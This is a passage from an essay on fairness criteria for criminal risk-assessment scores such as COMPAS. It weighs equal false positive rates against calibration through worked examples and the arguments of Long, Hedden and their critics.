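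This argument is persuasive if we imagine moving Filbert's paper to the other section. It is less persuasive if we consider a typical A student, who faces a greater risk of a wrong grade in section 2. The dispute is partly about which comparison fairness requires. Long prefers the first because a teacher sees only the paper and, like a judge, doesn't know what each person deserves.

Long similarly explains the appeal of "equality of opportunity" with the example of a caving trip for people under six feet tall, which has 120 places and 150 eligible people. A fair lottery would give each eligible person, man or woman, a one in five chance of being excluded. Fairness requires equal rates among the eligible in this case because the organiser knows who is eligible. A judge does not know who will reoffend, and can usually equalise the rates only by applying different cut-offs to people with the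 same estimated risk.

Long presents the conflict between equal false positive rates and equal treatment as unavoidable, but a single cut-off can sometimes achieve both. Suppose group A contains 50 people with an 80 percent risk of reoffending and 50 with a 20 percent risk, while group B contains 40 people with a 70 percent risk and 60 with a 20 percent risk. The scores are accurate, so 50 percent of A and 40 percent of B reoffend. A cut-off of 50 percent flags 10 of the 50 people in A who don't reoffend and 12 of the 60 in B, which is 20 percent of each. This result depends on how the risks are distributed in the example, and a single cut-off rarely produces equal rates in real data.

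Long's cash-transfer case, in which officials pay people at high risk of rearrest, is harder for defenders of the metric to answer. Equalising false positive rates there would require a higher cut-off for Black people, so they would receive fewer payments. This is a good objection to equalising false positive rates in every setting. It is a weaker objection to equal opportunity, which in this case would compare people who are rearrested, because the payments are meant for them.

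Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, uses coins to reach a similar conclusion. Each person in two rooms holds a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads whenever that chance is above one half. Suppose room A has 50 coins with an 80 percent chance and 50 with a 20 percent chance, while room B has 20 of the first kind and 80 of the second. Of the coins that land tails, the algorithm will wrongly predict heads for about 20 percent in A and 6 percent in B. Nobody has treated either room unfairly, so Hedden concludes that fairness can't require equal error rates. The example rules out all the usual statistical criteria except calibration within groups.

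Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues reply in *People Are Not Coins* (2022) that most predictions about people rest on data about other, similar people. A coin's mark gives that coin's true chance of landing heads, but a COMPAS score groups a defendant with people who have similar records, and different questions would group the same defendant with different people.

A score can be calibrated and still treat a group badly. Suppose a tool gave every Black defendant in Broward County a score of 51 percent, the group's average, but assessed white defendants individually. Both groups' scores would be calibrated. With a cut-off of 50 percent, the tool would flag every Black defendant, including all those who would not reoffend. Long accepts that calibration is not enough and would object to the tool's needless inaccuracy. But most people would notice the problem because of the 100 percent false positive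 rate.

Calibration also depends on the label. Long acknowledges that COMPAS scores may be calibrated for arrests and still exaggerate the risk of crime for Black defendants if police arrest them more readily. Cooper and Abrams argue more broadly that researchers too easily assume they can measure fairness without regard to history. Their criticism applies to calibration as much as to equal error rates.

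### If the critics are right

If Long and Hedden are right, a correctly coded equal opportunity gap does not show that a score is unfair, but it still shows how many harmless people in each group a court might detain. Long accepts that this can matter indirectly. When a large share of a community's harmless members are in jail, the damage to families and work may build up, and outsiders may draw harmful conclusions about the community. Either effect would make further wrongful detentions worse and could justify a higher cut-off. A gap can also be a sign that scores are miscalibrated. In both cases, someone using the figure with the outcomes swapped would look at the wrong people.

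The critics' own approach also needs correct labels. Swapping the labels does not affect calibration. If 70 percent of people with a score of 0.7 reoffend, then 30 percent do not, and a recoded score of 0.3 is just as accurate. But the swap changes the cut-off for flagging someone. Suppose a court decides that a wrongful detention (a false positive) is three times as bad as a wrongful release (a false negative). With reoffending coded as 1, the software flags people whose risk is above 75 percent. If a programmer recodes reoffending as 0 but leaves the weights on the two errors unchanged, "false positive" now means a reoffender whom the tool rated low-risk, and the software flags everyone whose risk is above 25 percent.
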